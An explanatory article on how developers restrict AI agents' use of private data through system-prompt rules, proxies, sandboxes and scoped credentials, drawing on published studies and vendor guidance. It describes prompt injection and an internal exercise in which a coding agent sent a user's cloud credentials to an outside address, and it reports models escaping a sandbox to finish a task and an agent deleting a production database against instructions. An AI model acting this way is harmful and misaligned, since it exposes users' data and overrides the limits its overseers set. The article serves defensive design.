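# Restricting what AI agents do with private data: custom proxies and system-prompt rules

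## What is an AI agent, and where can its actions be restricted?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it marks the task as complete. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, handle purchases and write software, and much of that work requires private data. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But an agent that answers customers can hardly do so without customer data, so its developers need a way to restrict what it does with that data.

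Developers commonly restrict an agent's actions in two ways. They can write rules into the instructions that the model reads, or they can build a proxy, a program that the agent's requests must pass through and that can refuse them. These methods act at different points between a user's request and its effect.

### From a request to an action

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send an email on its own. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a five-step process through which a developer's program can carry out such actions for the model. The program sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request for one of those tools with the arguments filled in. The program runs the matching code and sends the output back to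 the model. The model then either writes its final answer or makes more tool calls, which repeat the cycle. For example, if a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns a call to a weather function with "Paris" as the location, the program looks up the temperature, and the model writes a sentence that includes it.

The model only outputs proposed actions, such as looking something up, and ordinary software either carries them out or blocks them. This separation makes restriction possible because a developer can try to influence which actions the model outputs, or can put a check between a proposed action and its effect.

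The program that runs the loop is called the harness. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) defines it as the software connecting the model to its prompts, context and tools. The harness often runs on the user's machine even when the model runs on a company's servers. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, and the harness places it in the context before the user's messages. The model therefore receives the developer's rules and the tool results in the same stream of text.

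### A support assistant and its three rules

Take a company that sets up a support assistant. The assistant can read tickets, look up customer records and send email. Its developer wants it to keep three rules:

1. The project rule: read only project A's tickets.
2. The address rule: never reveal customers' email addresses.
3. The recipient rule: write only to the customer who opened the ticket.

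These rules differ in what information is needed to check them. For the project rule, it is enough to know which project the requested ticket in a single call belongs to. The recipient rule also requires information from outside the call, because checking an outgoing email depends on which ticket the assistant is working on and who opened it. The address rule applies to content, so a check has to recognise an address in the body of an email or in an attachment, even if the address has been altered.

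### Why a credential reaches further than the job

The assistant also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as evidence of permission. Many web services issue them through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act on an account without giving it the password. An OAuth token has scopes, each of which permits a kind of operation. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, point out that a scope doesn't specify the details of an operation. A user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob can only give it permission to make transfers, and the bank can't learn the amount or the recipient from that permission. The token is also typically a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it for anything within its scopes.

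This limit affects the project rule if the company keeps its tickets in Jira, Atlassian's ticket tracker. Atlassian's *Jira scopes for OAuth 2.0 (3LO) and Forge apps* lists more than a hundred scopes, none of them specific to a single project. The scope that Atlassian recommends for reading tickets covers project and ticket data in general. The corresponding scope for writing lets a program delete tickets as well as post comments.

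*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a similar case on GitHub, the code-hosting service. An agent summarising one repository's open issues needs two read-only tools. An older type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. A narrower token would suit that task, but the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

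The principle of least privilege, under which each task carries only the permissions it needs, goes back to the 1970s. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for permissions by role because nobody could re-issue an employee's permissions for every task. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent inherits the access of a role-based credential without the judgement that kept a person's use of it narrow. In their example, which is close to the project rule, an agent has to summarise issues from one engineering project, but its credential gives access to many, and the ticket service treats a read from the wrong project as valid. They work at Redpanda, which has built a policy proxy for this problem, so they have an interest in the diagnosis,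 but Atlassian's list of scopes supports it.

A credential determines what the assistant can reach, but not which part of that the current ticket requires. The developer wrote the three rules to try to specify that part.

### Misuse, error and attack

*How we contain Claude across products*, by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts the risks by source. A user can misuse the agent, through malice or carelessness, as when a clerk asks the support assistant for every customer's address. The model can misbehave even when nobody asked for anything harmful. Outsiders can attack the agent through its tools, files and network connections.

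Model misbehaviour ranges from alarming to mundane. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, to complete a task. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that a model may pass more data to an outside tool than the user expected, even with no attacker involved. The support assistant might also quote a customer's whole record in a reply because the record looked relevant.

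Prompt injection, the attack most particular to agents, uses text in the agent's context to get the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Anyone who can open a ticket can put text into the support assistant's context. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably tell the developer's instructions from a stranger's when both are in the same sequence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agrees in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a person directly tricks a model into producing something embarrassing. A developer who confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as the model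 vendor's problem, even though the data at risk belong to the developer's own customers.

An attack can also look like an ordinary request from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included, among routine-looking steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the attacker's instructions, a defence that relies on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect.

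A successful injection can become a theft when an agent has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a means of sending data out. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. An outsider can't instruct an agent that reads only trusted text, and the data can't leave if the agent has no way to send them out. The support assistant has all three because its job is to read strangers' tickets, consult customer records and send replies. Data can also leave through less obvious channels than email, since any tool that can load an image from the web can send data to whoever runs the server.

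Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the combination of things an agent holds, not from any single call. Looking up a record and answering a ticket are both legitimate actions for the assistant, so a check that examines each call separately can approve both and still let the record out. The recipient rule limits who can receive mail, but the attacker may be the customer who opened the ticket, in which case the rule permits mail to the attacker. Whether the record leaks then depends on what the assistant has read and what it puts in the message.

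### Five places for a restriction

A developer can put a restriction in the model's instructions, in the harness, in the operating system, on the network or tool path, or in the service that holds the data.

Instructions are the quickest to set up. The developer writes the three rules into the system prompt in plain English, and the model reads them on every turn of the loop. Instructions can cover all three rules, even the address rule, which is hard to define precisely. OpenAI has its models give developers' messages precedence over users' messages. But no software checks whether the model follows the rules, and models sometimes break them. Anthropic describes system prompts as influencing what an agent tends to do without limiting what it can do.

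The harness executes the tool calls, so it can also refuse them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes how permission rules in Claude Code determine whether a call runs, stops or waits for the user's approval. A developer can also design the tools so that the wrong call is impossible. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in an argument that the program already has. For the recipient rule, the developer can leave the recipient field out of the email tool and have the harness take the address from the ticket, so the model cannot choose another recipient. This also helps with the address rule, because the model does not need to see the address to send a reply, although addresses may still appear in customer records and tickets.

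Such checks have to run on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support-ticket agent that checks permissions broadly at start-up and then reuses the stored results. When an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent can still invoke sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check.

The usual restriction in the operating system is a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks that a program can reach, regardless of what the model proposes. A sandbox keeps the assistant away from the rest of the machine, including stored credentials. It does little to enforce the three rules directly, because a ticket or a recipient is neither a file nor a process.

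A proxy sits on the network or tool path. One type, the egress proxy, controls which outside addresses the agent can reach, and another, the tool gateway, examines each tool call and its arguments. An egress proxy that looks only at addresses can limit the assistant to the ticket service and the mail service, but it can't distinguish project A's tickets from project B's because both come from the same address. A tool gateway that can look up a ticket's project could refuse calls for project B's tickets.

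The service that holds the data can enforce the project rule most firmly. Atlassian explains that Jira enforces its own permissions regardless of a token's scopes, so a program cannot read a project that its user lacks permission to browse. If the company gives the assistant its own Jira account with access only to project A, no text in a ticket can widen that access. The recipient rule is harder to enforce at the service, because an ordinary mail service receives a message from a valid account and has no record of the ticket that prompted it.

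### Fixed tools and coding agents

How much each place matters depends on the kind of agent. The support assistant has a fixed set of tools, so its developer can check whether each one could break any of the three rules. As a rough guideline, OpenAI suggests giving a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of each turn, which is few enough for a person to review.

A coding agent can write code and run it. Claude Code works on its user's machine with access to files, the network and the shell, the command line used to start other programs. Anthropic considers coding agents of limited use without such access. The list of tools may still be short, but one of them runs any command the model writes, so the developer can no longer tell from the list what the agent can do.

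Suppose the company gives the support assistant a shell so that it can analyse exported tickets. The email tool still has no recipient field, but if the mail credential is on the same machine, a script the assistant writes can bypass that tool and send mail without the harness setting the recipient. The rule now depends on the sandbox, the network path and where the developer keeps the credential. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends keeping the harness, with its approvals and audit logs, on trusted infrastructure and running the model's commands in a separate sandbox with narrow credentials. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to each outgoing request. Code inside the sandbox then has no credential to steal, but it can still send any request that the proxy will accept.

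## What restrictions do developers use today?

Many developers combine restrictions in several of these places, but it is hard to say how common each kind is because most restrictions are in private code and prompts. Researchers can count only what developers publish, and the largest counts cover instruction files. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a text file that a coding agent loads into its context at the start of a session. It serves roughly the same purpose as the support assistant's system prompt.

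### Security rules in public instruction files

Few of these files cover security. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 GitHub repositories and had a random sample of 332 read by hand. Two readers recorded which of 16 subjects each file covered, and a third resolved their disagreements. Security appeared in 14.8% of the sample, or about 49 files, while testing procedures appeared in 75.9%.

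For *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) gathered 12,110 rule files for Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. They reported that about 4.4% of the instructions they labelled concerned security. That percentage comes from only 65 files, 14 of them in a newer format that the larger collection does not include, and they call the sample unrepresentative. The 4.4% is the sum of 2.5% for security practices and 1.9% for access control, but a table in the same paper puts access control at 1.0%.

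The 14.8% is a share of files and the 4.4% is a share of labelled passages, so the difference between them doesn't show that Cursor's users care less about security than other developers. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites both percentages next to the sizes of the full collections, which makes them look better supported than they are.

Neither percentage measures restrictions on agents. Most of the security content is advice about the software that the agent writes, such as how to protect a program's database from malicious input, so a file can contain plenty of it without limiting what the agent itself reads or sends. The security count could also miss restrictions on agents, because Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had a separate category for the agent's role and behaviour, which they found in 24.1% of files.

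Yan's own count is more direct. Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for lines containing words such as "must" and "never", then had a language model pick out the rules whose violation could cause a security or privacy harm. This produced 870 rules, spread across 201 files (about 42%). Claude Code's built-in settings could enforce few of them. The share of files is far higher than 14.8%, probably in part because a single line was enough for a file to count. The true figure is likely higher still, because the word search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in 50 of the files that a person read in full.

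Only 54 of the 870 rules concerned personal data. The model assigned 290 to authorization and approval, 248 to destructive commands and 140 to passwords and other secrets. These labels are rough, because a human reader often chose a different subject. One personal-data rule forbids logging passwords, bank account numbers or customers' locations. Like the support assistant's address rule, it restricts content.

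All three studies examined public code, much of it from small projects. In the Cursor collection, 68.5% of repositories had a single contributor, and Sun and colleagues suggest that many were toy projects. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues tried to exclude such projects by requiring at least five GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks. But public code doesn't include system prompts that companies keep unpublished, such as the one for a company's support assistant, so we can't tell from these studies how often developers write something like the recipient rule.

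### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent before an action and asks the user to allow it. Claude Code launched with these prompts as its main defence. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic noticed this "approval fatigue" within weeks.

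At a 93% approval rate, a user who answers 100 prompts clicks "allow" about 93 times. A harmful request therefore arrives in the middle of a long run of routine approvals, and the user has to notice that it is different. The rate does not prove that users were careless, because a careful user would also have approved nearly all of the agent's requests if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic does not report how many approved actions a careful user would have refused.

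The user also has to understand the request. Anthropic considers approval workable for Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read a shell command. It did not expect that of people using Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, so it ran that agent in a virtual machine instead. Even an expert's review gives little protection when the experts entered the harmful instruction themselves, as in the phishing exercise described earlier. An employee who has just pasted in a colleague's apparently routine prompt has a reason to approve the steps that follow from it.

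Anthropic later gave Claude Code an operating-system sandbox, in which the agent can read files and can write within the project folder but has no network access by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%. This measures interruptions, not harm prevented, but it implies that a fixed boundary could settle most permission requests and leave users more attention for the rest. Both figures come from Anthropic's data on its own product, and Anthropic gives no sample sizes.

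People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They were watching for the agent to go off course instead of judging each step. That can work for a bug fix, where the user can undo a mistake, but it suits private data less well, because the user can't get a customer's record back once the support assistant has sent it.

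### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Developers who don't want to approve each action usually isolate the agent. The lightest option is an operating-system sandbox. A container gives the agent its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent escape. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly because it runs its own kernel.

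Stronger isolation adds complexity and can slow programs down. Anthropic rates its own sandbox software as low in complexity and virtual machines as medium to high. It places gVisor, a layer that handles most of the requests a program would otherwise send to the kernel, between containers and virtual machines. gVisor barely slows pure computation but can make tasks that open and close many files 10 to 200 times slower.

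Even a virtual machine doesn't enforce the support assistant's three rules, because inside it the assistant needs access to the customer records and a way to send replies.

### What four developers built for themselves

Four developers' accounts of their own setups show what people try to protect. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, from March 2026, describes a developer's attempt to stop private data from leaking. The coding agents already ran in a virtual machine with access to little code, but they could still contact any address on the internet, and the developer had been approving each connection by hand. The developer replaced manual approval with Squid, a widely used proxy program, which refuses connections to any destination not on an allowlist. Firewall rules in the virtual machine force web traffic through Squid.

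Twelve addresses were enough because the agents needed little beyond software packages and the model providers' services. The developer does web research in an ordinary browser chatbot, which has almost no access to private data. This mostly separates private data from untrusted text, two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The drawback is that the coding agents can no longer look things up on the web.

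*How I Sandbox AI Coding Agents* describes a developer's setup for protecting clients' information and credentials. Each client's project has its own virtual machine, and each task runs in a container that the developer's software deletes afterwards. The agent holds only placeholder credentials, and a proxy outside the container swaps in the real ones. The proxy also uses an AI model to judge whether each connection fits a written policy. This makes the proxy less predictable, and the model blocked some internal addresses that the policy explicitly allowed. A separate check on shell commands at first covered those that the developer's software started but missed those that the agent started. The developer discovered this only by testing the check with a malicious command.

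*Proxies, Sandboxes and Agent Security* also focuses on protecting credentials. It describes an agent meant to diagnose and repair faults in a home network of servers whenever an alert fired. The agent could search the web, so a malicious page might instruct it to send out its passwords. To prevent this, the author had a language model write a small proxy that replaces fake credentials with real ones. However, a browser rejected the proxy's security certificates, and a chat library ignored the proxy setting. The published configuration also leaves the allowlist off, so the proxy hides the passwords but doesn't limit which sites the agent can contact.

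Tilaa's *How to sandbox your AI coding agent* (2026) describes a developer's setup from August 2026 for protecting the computer itself. The agent needed Docker, a program for running containers, but direct access to Docker's controls would have given it the equivalent of full administrator rights. The developer therefore built a proxy in front of those controls that blocks dangerous operations, such as starting a container with special privileges. The setup leaves network access unrestricted, so it does not stop the agent from sending out data it can read.

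All four developers distrusted the model enough to build a boundary outside it, and at least two did so to let the agent work unattended. Three of the four posts are about coding agents. The posts show what a homemade proxy involves, but not how common such proxies are, because a developer who relies on one line in CLAUDE.md has little reason to write about it.

### Tokens, workload identity and custom proxies

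*Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), from the network and computing provider Cloudflare, compares three ways of giving an agent access to another service. The simplest is an API token, a credential that the developer places in the agent's environment. Cloudflare considers it the least secure, because the agent might leak the token, and the developer has to keep replacing it to limit the damage.

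With workload identity, the agent receives a token that proves only which program it is. It exchanges this for an access token that expires very soon, and the developer can cancel the agent's identity when the task ends. But many services don't support this exchange, so the developer has to build one.

Cloudflare considers a custom proxy the most flexible of the three, because a developer can write any rule into it and combine it with workload identity. It is also harder to set up. The developer has to route all of the agent's traffic through the proxy, keep the rules easy to change and avoid slowing every request.

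Cloudflare published this comparison to announce its own product, a programmable proxy for agents that run in its sandboxes. It concluded that the product meets all eight criteria, but reported no tests. One criterion is that a developer shouldn't have to rely on the other service for detailed permissions, which favours proxies. Cloudflare therefore gives no credit to the simplest way to enforce the project rule, a separate Jira account that can read only project A. The difficulties it lists are real, though, as the home-network author's trouble with two programs shows.

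The strongest argument for a proxy is that it can supply permissions that the service lacks. For example, ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me* explains that the Gmail OAuth scopes one personal agent requests for reading, sending and modifying mail apply to every message in the account. A user cannot limit access to one folder through the scopes alone.

At least two developers have published proxies that add such limits. engie's *gmail-proxy* lets an agent read only messages with a chosen label and write drafts, but gives it no tool for sending or deleting. ryanfren describes *AgentCloak* as a similar service that blocks mail from banks and government agencies and removes email addresses from what the agent sees. ryanfren also runs a hosted version, so the description is partly an advertisement. These proxies are closer to the support assistant than any of the coding setups are.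 The label limits which mail the agent can read, much as the project rule limits tickets, and removing addresses is an attempt to enforce the address rule.

### Why developers choose each route

Written rules appeal to developers mainly because they are easy to add. A developer can add "never reveal customers' email addresses" in one sentence, without writing code or learning how networks work. Developers routinely add text to the files that hold their instructions for agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that changes to CLAUDE.md files added a median of 57 words and removed a median of fewer than 15.

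Written rules can also appear to work. In one repository that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined, about 61% of the lines an agent added broke the project's indentation style before the developers wrote a rule about it, and 11% did afterwards. The researchers note that two such cases can't establish that the rule caused the change, and indentation is much easier to handle than private data. But a developer who sees such an improvement has some reason to make the next restriction a written rule too.

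Building a proxy takes much more work than writing a system-prompt rule, but the restriction doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A software developer writing for INNOQ, who normally avoids network configuration, had to set up Squid, configure individual programs to use it and write firewall rules that disappeared whenever the virtual machine restarted. The developer could then let agents run long tasks with their permission prompts switched off.

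The support assistant's developer would face the same choice for each rule separately. If the Jira account could only access project A, the project rule would not need a proxy, but the recipient rule would still need a check in the harness or a tool gateway. For the address rule, a filter like ryanfren's could remove addresses written in the usual form, and the developer would probably still add a sentence to the system prompt to cover other forms.

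## What can a rule in the system prompt do?

A rule in the system prompt can make an agent less likely to propose a forbidden action. It can't prevent the action, because the agent keeps the tools and credentials it would need. For the support assistant, the developer might write:

> You answer customers' support tickets. Read only tickets from project A. Never reveal a customer's email address. Send email only to the customer who opened the ticket you are working on. If a request seems to need an exception, ask a member of the support team before you act.

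### How the rule affects the model

A language model generates text in small pieces, one at a time, and everything in its context affects which piece is likely to come next. Suppose a customer asks whether anyone else has reported the same fault, and the closest match is a ticket in project B. Without the project rule, the model will probably propose a call that reads that ticket. Having the rule in its context makes it more likely to search only project A.

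The rule changes nothing else. The ticket tool still accepts project B ticket numbers, and the assistant's token still works for project B unless the developer has narrowed its permissions. If the model proposes a call for one of those tickets despite the rule, the harness runs it.

Unlike a sentence in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's permission rules restrict which tools and commands the agent can use. According to Anthropic, if a user denies a whole tool, Claude Code removes it from the model's context. If a user denies only certain commands, the tool stays available and Claude Code blocks the calls that match.

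The wording of a rule still matters. Anthropic says its model follows specific, concise instructions more consistently. OpenAI recommends giving examples of situations the agent might not expect. For the recipient rule, the developer could describe a customer who asks the assistant to copy in a colleague, and tell the assistant to decline.

### How models rank conflicting instructions

If a customer writes "please send this to my accountant" in a ticket, the request conflicts with the recipient rule. AI companies train their models to resolve such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the sources of instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. Under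 the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October, the model should obey developers and users except in certain categories, such as requests that could cause serious harm.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions in five levels, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, the settings for an individual user, the user's messages, and data and tool outputs. If two instructions are compatible, the model should follow both, but if they conflict, it should follow the higher-ranked one. The model therefore has to order all ten pairs of levels correctly. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), existing models learn a fixed set of fewer than five levels, and it is unclear whether they can handle more.

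*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train this priority. The researchers used a second model to rewrite half of the user prompts in their training set to conflict with the system prompt. They rewarded the model being trained for following the system prompt while still helping with whatever didn't conflict. A model that learned this well would refuse to email the accountant but still answer the rest of the ticket. However, the training only produces a tendency. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that a model can still give the lower-priority request too much weight.

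The model also has to recognise a conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives an example in which a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent then reads an email through a tool. Depending on the conversation, the same email may be only information or may imply that the agent should send the details to an outsider. The support assistant has this difficulty with every ticket. Tickets reach it as tool outputs, the lowest level in the hierarchy, but its job is to carry out many of the requests in them, so its developer can't just tell it to ignore all instructions in tickets.

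Where a developer puts text affects its priority. OpenAI warns against putting untrusted text in developer messages because the model gives those messages priority. A developer who pasted each ticket into the system prompt would give a stranger's words the same priority as the three rules. Instruction files can have lower priority than developers expect. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* explains that Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, immediately after the system prompt. If the model ranked messages only by type, a rule in that file would have no priority over what the user typed later.

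### How many written rules have a built-in equivalent?

A developer who writes "never" in CLAUDE.md may assume that Claude Code will enforce the rule. Yan measured how often a built-in control could enforce such a rule. Yan examined 647 repositories from a GitHub search on 14 August 2026 and kept the 481 whose main CLAUDE.md was mostly in English and at least 500 characters long. The search returned at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, so the files are not a random sample. A word search of the files found 4,661 lines or sentences, from which the language model Claude Sonnet 5 picked out 870 security rules.

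The same model compared each rule with a fixed table of Claude Code's documented controls, such as permission rules and sandbox settings. To match, a control had to cover the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and whose approval the rule required. A control that would also block many safe actions didn't count. Yan also excluded hooks, which can run a developer's own script before a tool call, because the study was about what developers could enforce without writing code.

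The model found a match for 144 of the 870 rules, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers, and their labels disagreed with most of its matches. After they resolved their own disagreements, Yan estimated that 4.4% of the rules had a full equivalent, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The low estimate isn't the result of one strict reader, because the practitioners had already agreed on 111 of the 115 passages that both considered security rules.

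Yan doesn't report partial equivalents separately. The strict estimate counts them as having no match, so 95.6% of rules have no match and 4.4% have one. The match rate rose to 14.3% when one practitioner accepted any control that could target the rule's command, file path or web domain, even if it didn't cover the whole rule. The difference suggests that about one rule in ten has a partial equivalent, but this is rough because the looser estimate has an interval of 7.6% to 23.4%.

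"Do not run rails credentials" has a full equivalent in Claude Code's built-in controls, since a permission rule can deny that command. A rule to publish a software package only when making a release has a partial equivalent. Claude Code can block the publishing command or ask for approval every time, but it can't detect whether a release is under way. "Never commit secrets" has no equivalent because no built-in control checks the contents of commits. The address rule also concerns content, and even by the model's generous count, only 3 of the 54 rules about personal data had a match.

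A permission rule can restrict less than it appears to. Anthropic cautions that a rule for a shell command checks the text of the command and isn't a security boundary around the program.

Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only" channel because a developer who adds a rule gets no sign of whether anything enforces it, whereas faulty code often fails to compile or fails a test. Yan suggests that agent products could show beside each rule whether a control enforces it.

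Some of the 95.6% of rules may have been protected, since a team might enforce them with hooks or other checks that Yan didn't look for. The study covers only one product's controls at one date. In a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, the model found matches for 25.1% of rules, compared with 16.6% in the first, but nobody checked the second collection's labels by hand.

### How many could ordinary code enforce?

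In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules in 80 agent security and safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing agents. Forty-nine benchmarks gave the agent no security or safety rules, and 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven had rules precise enough to check.

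The researchers analysed two of those seven, one for an airline's customer service and one for a voice assistant in a car. They added a benchmark for medical records that had no such rules, and had language models write some. They then judged whether code could enforce each rule:

| Agent | Rules analysed | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
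| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Most of the code would be simple. For example, before cancelling a ticket, the program can check that it belongs to the customer who asked. Other rules need a fixed confirmation step or a prewritten reply. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable rules, all medical, need software that tracks the order of calls or how information moves.

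The 74% applies to rules that were already precise, and most of the benchmarks had no such rules. A rule such as "be careful with private information" would have to become much more specific before code could enforce it. The researchers also counted some rules as enforceable without building checks for them. They left out ten of the medical checks because these needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each medicine.

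Some of the checks also depend on information from the model. In the airline test, the model supplies the customer's identity as an extra argument when it cancels a ticket, so the check is reliable only if other software has established who the customer is.

Yan's 4.4% and this 74% are compatible because Yan counted controls that already existed in a general coding agent, while Hong and colleagues counted checks that a developer could add, mostly to agents with a fixed set of tools. Yan's classifier also labelled 446 of the 870 rules as ones that extra code could check, 181 as needing judgement and 99 as depending on information Claude Code can't see. No person validated those labels, and Yan warns against using them to estimate how far extra code could close the gap.

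### The "Pretty Please" argument

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) argues that developers shouldn't rely on the model to enforce a rule when a program could do it. The paper compares how precise a policy is with how reliably a mechanism enforces it. A program can apply a precise policy, such as a list of forbidden words, every time, while a vague one, such as "prevent hateful speech", needs a trained model that will sometimes be wrong. Baracaldo considers both approaches reasonable, but thinks it is a mistake to have a precise policy and only ask the model to follow it, which the paper calls "Pretty Please" enforcement.

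A rule in the system prompt can't guarantee that a model will obey it, partly because the model's behaviour has an element of chance. The model may break the rule after an ordinary error, such as a missing file, or because an attacker has manipulated it. Baracaldo cites an incident in which an agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Access controls on the database could have prevented the deletion.

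Baracaldo also worries that system-prompt rules give developers false confidence, because a developer can write any policy into a prompt, including policies that a prompt enforces badly. A written rule also doesn't add a second layer of defence, because the model that applies the rule is the same one that might make the mistake. Better training can make that model more reliable, but a developer who wants another layer has to put it outside the model.

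The paper reports no new experiments, and IBM makes a tool gateway of the kind it recommends. But the central argument doesn't depend on IBM's product, and Hong and colleagues' tests support it. When no code enforced the rules, agents broke them in at least a fifth of tasks. OpenAI's guidance is harder to reconcile with the argument. OpenAI calls clearer prompts with examples the best remedy for an agent that might offer a refund it shouldn't, although it also recommends approvals and other checks. A refund limit is precise enough for a program to enforce, so Baracaldo's advice seems better in that case.

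The right approach is less clear when a rule only looks precise. Baracaldo gives "remove SSN and names" as an example of a policy that pattern matching can enforce. US Social Security numbers have a standard format, but names don't, and many names are also ordinary words. A developer who followed Baracaldo's advice and installed a filter could still miss many names.

### What written rules do well

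Baracaldo doesn't object to written rules as guidance, and some requirements have no better mechanism. Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code couldn't enforce: keeping a certain tone, such as neutrality in a medical assistant, not inventing information, following a procedure in conversation, and using common sense. One airline rule says not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types "compensation", but then a customer who asks for "some money back" would get nothing, whereas a model can understand both requests.

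The same ability helps with private data. The support assistant's developer could write "treat unreleased features as confidential" without listing every phrase that might reveal one. They could also tell the assistant to include only the customer details a reply needs, which might stop it from quoting a whole record. A filter can search for an account number, but it can't easily tell whether the reply needs it.

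Written rules can also make an agent ask before it acts. Code can do this for actions that the developer lists in advance, as Claude Code does when a permission rule requires approval. The last sentence of the example prompt covers situations the developer didn't list. If a customer says she has changed jobs and wants her old tickets sent to a new address, the assistant can notice that this is unusual and ask the support team. But the assistant may not recognise the problem, so this sentence isn't enough for an action that always needs approval.

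Keeping a rule in the prompt can be useful even after code enforces it, because the agent can then choose a permitted action at the start instead of proposing a forbidden one and receiving an error. But models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, so removing enforced rules might help them follow the rest. Hong and colleagues kept every rule in the prompt in all their tests, so their results don't show whether keeping or removing enforced rules works better.

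### Which of the assistant's rules need the model?

Code can enforce the project rule completely, since it only has to look up each ticket's project. Stating the rule in the system prompt still helps the assistant avoid refused calls and explain to customers why it can't help.

Code can also enforce the recipient rule, but the developer then has to decide exactly who counts as an allowed recipient, which the sentence in the prompt doesn't specify. If a customer opens a ticket and one of the customer's colleagues takes over the conversation, the model might reasonably reply to either of them. A program that takes the address from the ticket will always write to the customer who opened it.

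A filter can only partly enforce the address rule, because it recognises only addresses written in the usual form. For other addresses, the developer depends on the written rule, perhaps with a second model to review outgoing messages, although that model could also misjudge them. The developer also has to decide whether the assistant may confirm a customer's own address to that customer, since "never reveal" forbids this if taken literally.

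## How often do agents break written rules, and why?

No single figure describes how often agents break written rules, because the rate depends heavily on the model and the situation. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the same tasks with the same rules, and one model broke the rule in 1% of tasks while another broke it in 90%. A developer who leaves part of the address rule to the model therefore needs to know what makes models break rules and which of those causes are likely to affect the support assistant.

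### Injected text competes with the rule

A ticket can contain an instruction that contradicts the developer's rules. The model receives both as text, and its training makes it likely, but not certain, to follow the developer. Anthropic reports that single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on Agent Red Teaming, a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adjusting each attack in response to earlier failures, the success rate was 5–6%.

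Even a 0.1% success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. Anyone can open a ticket with the support assistant, and opening another takes almost no effort.

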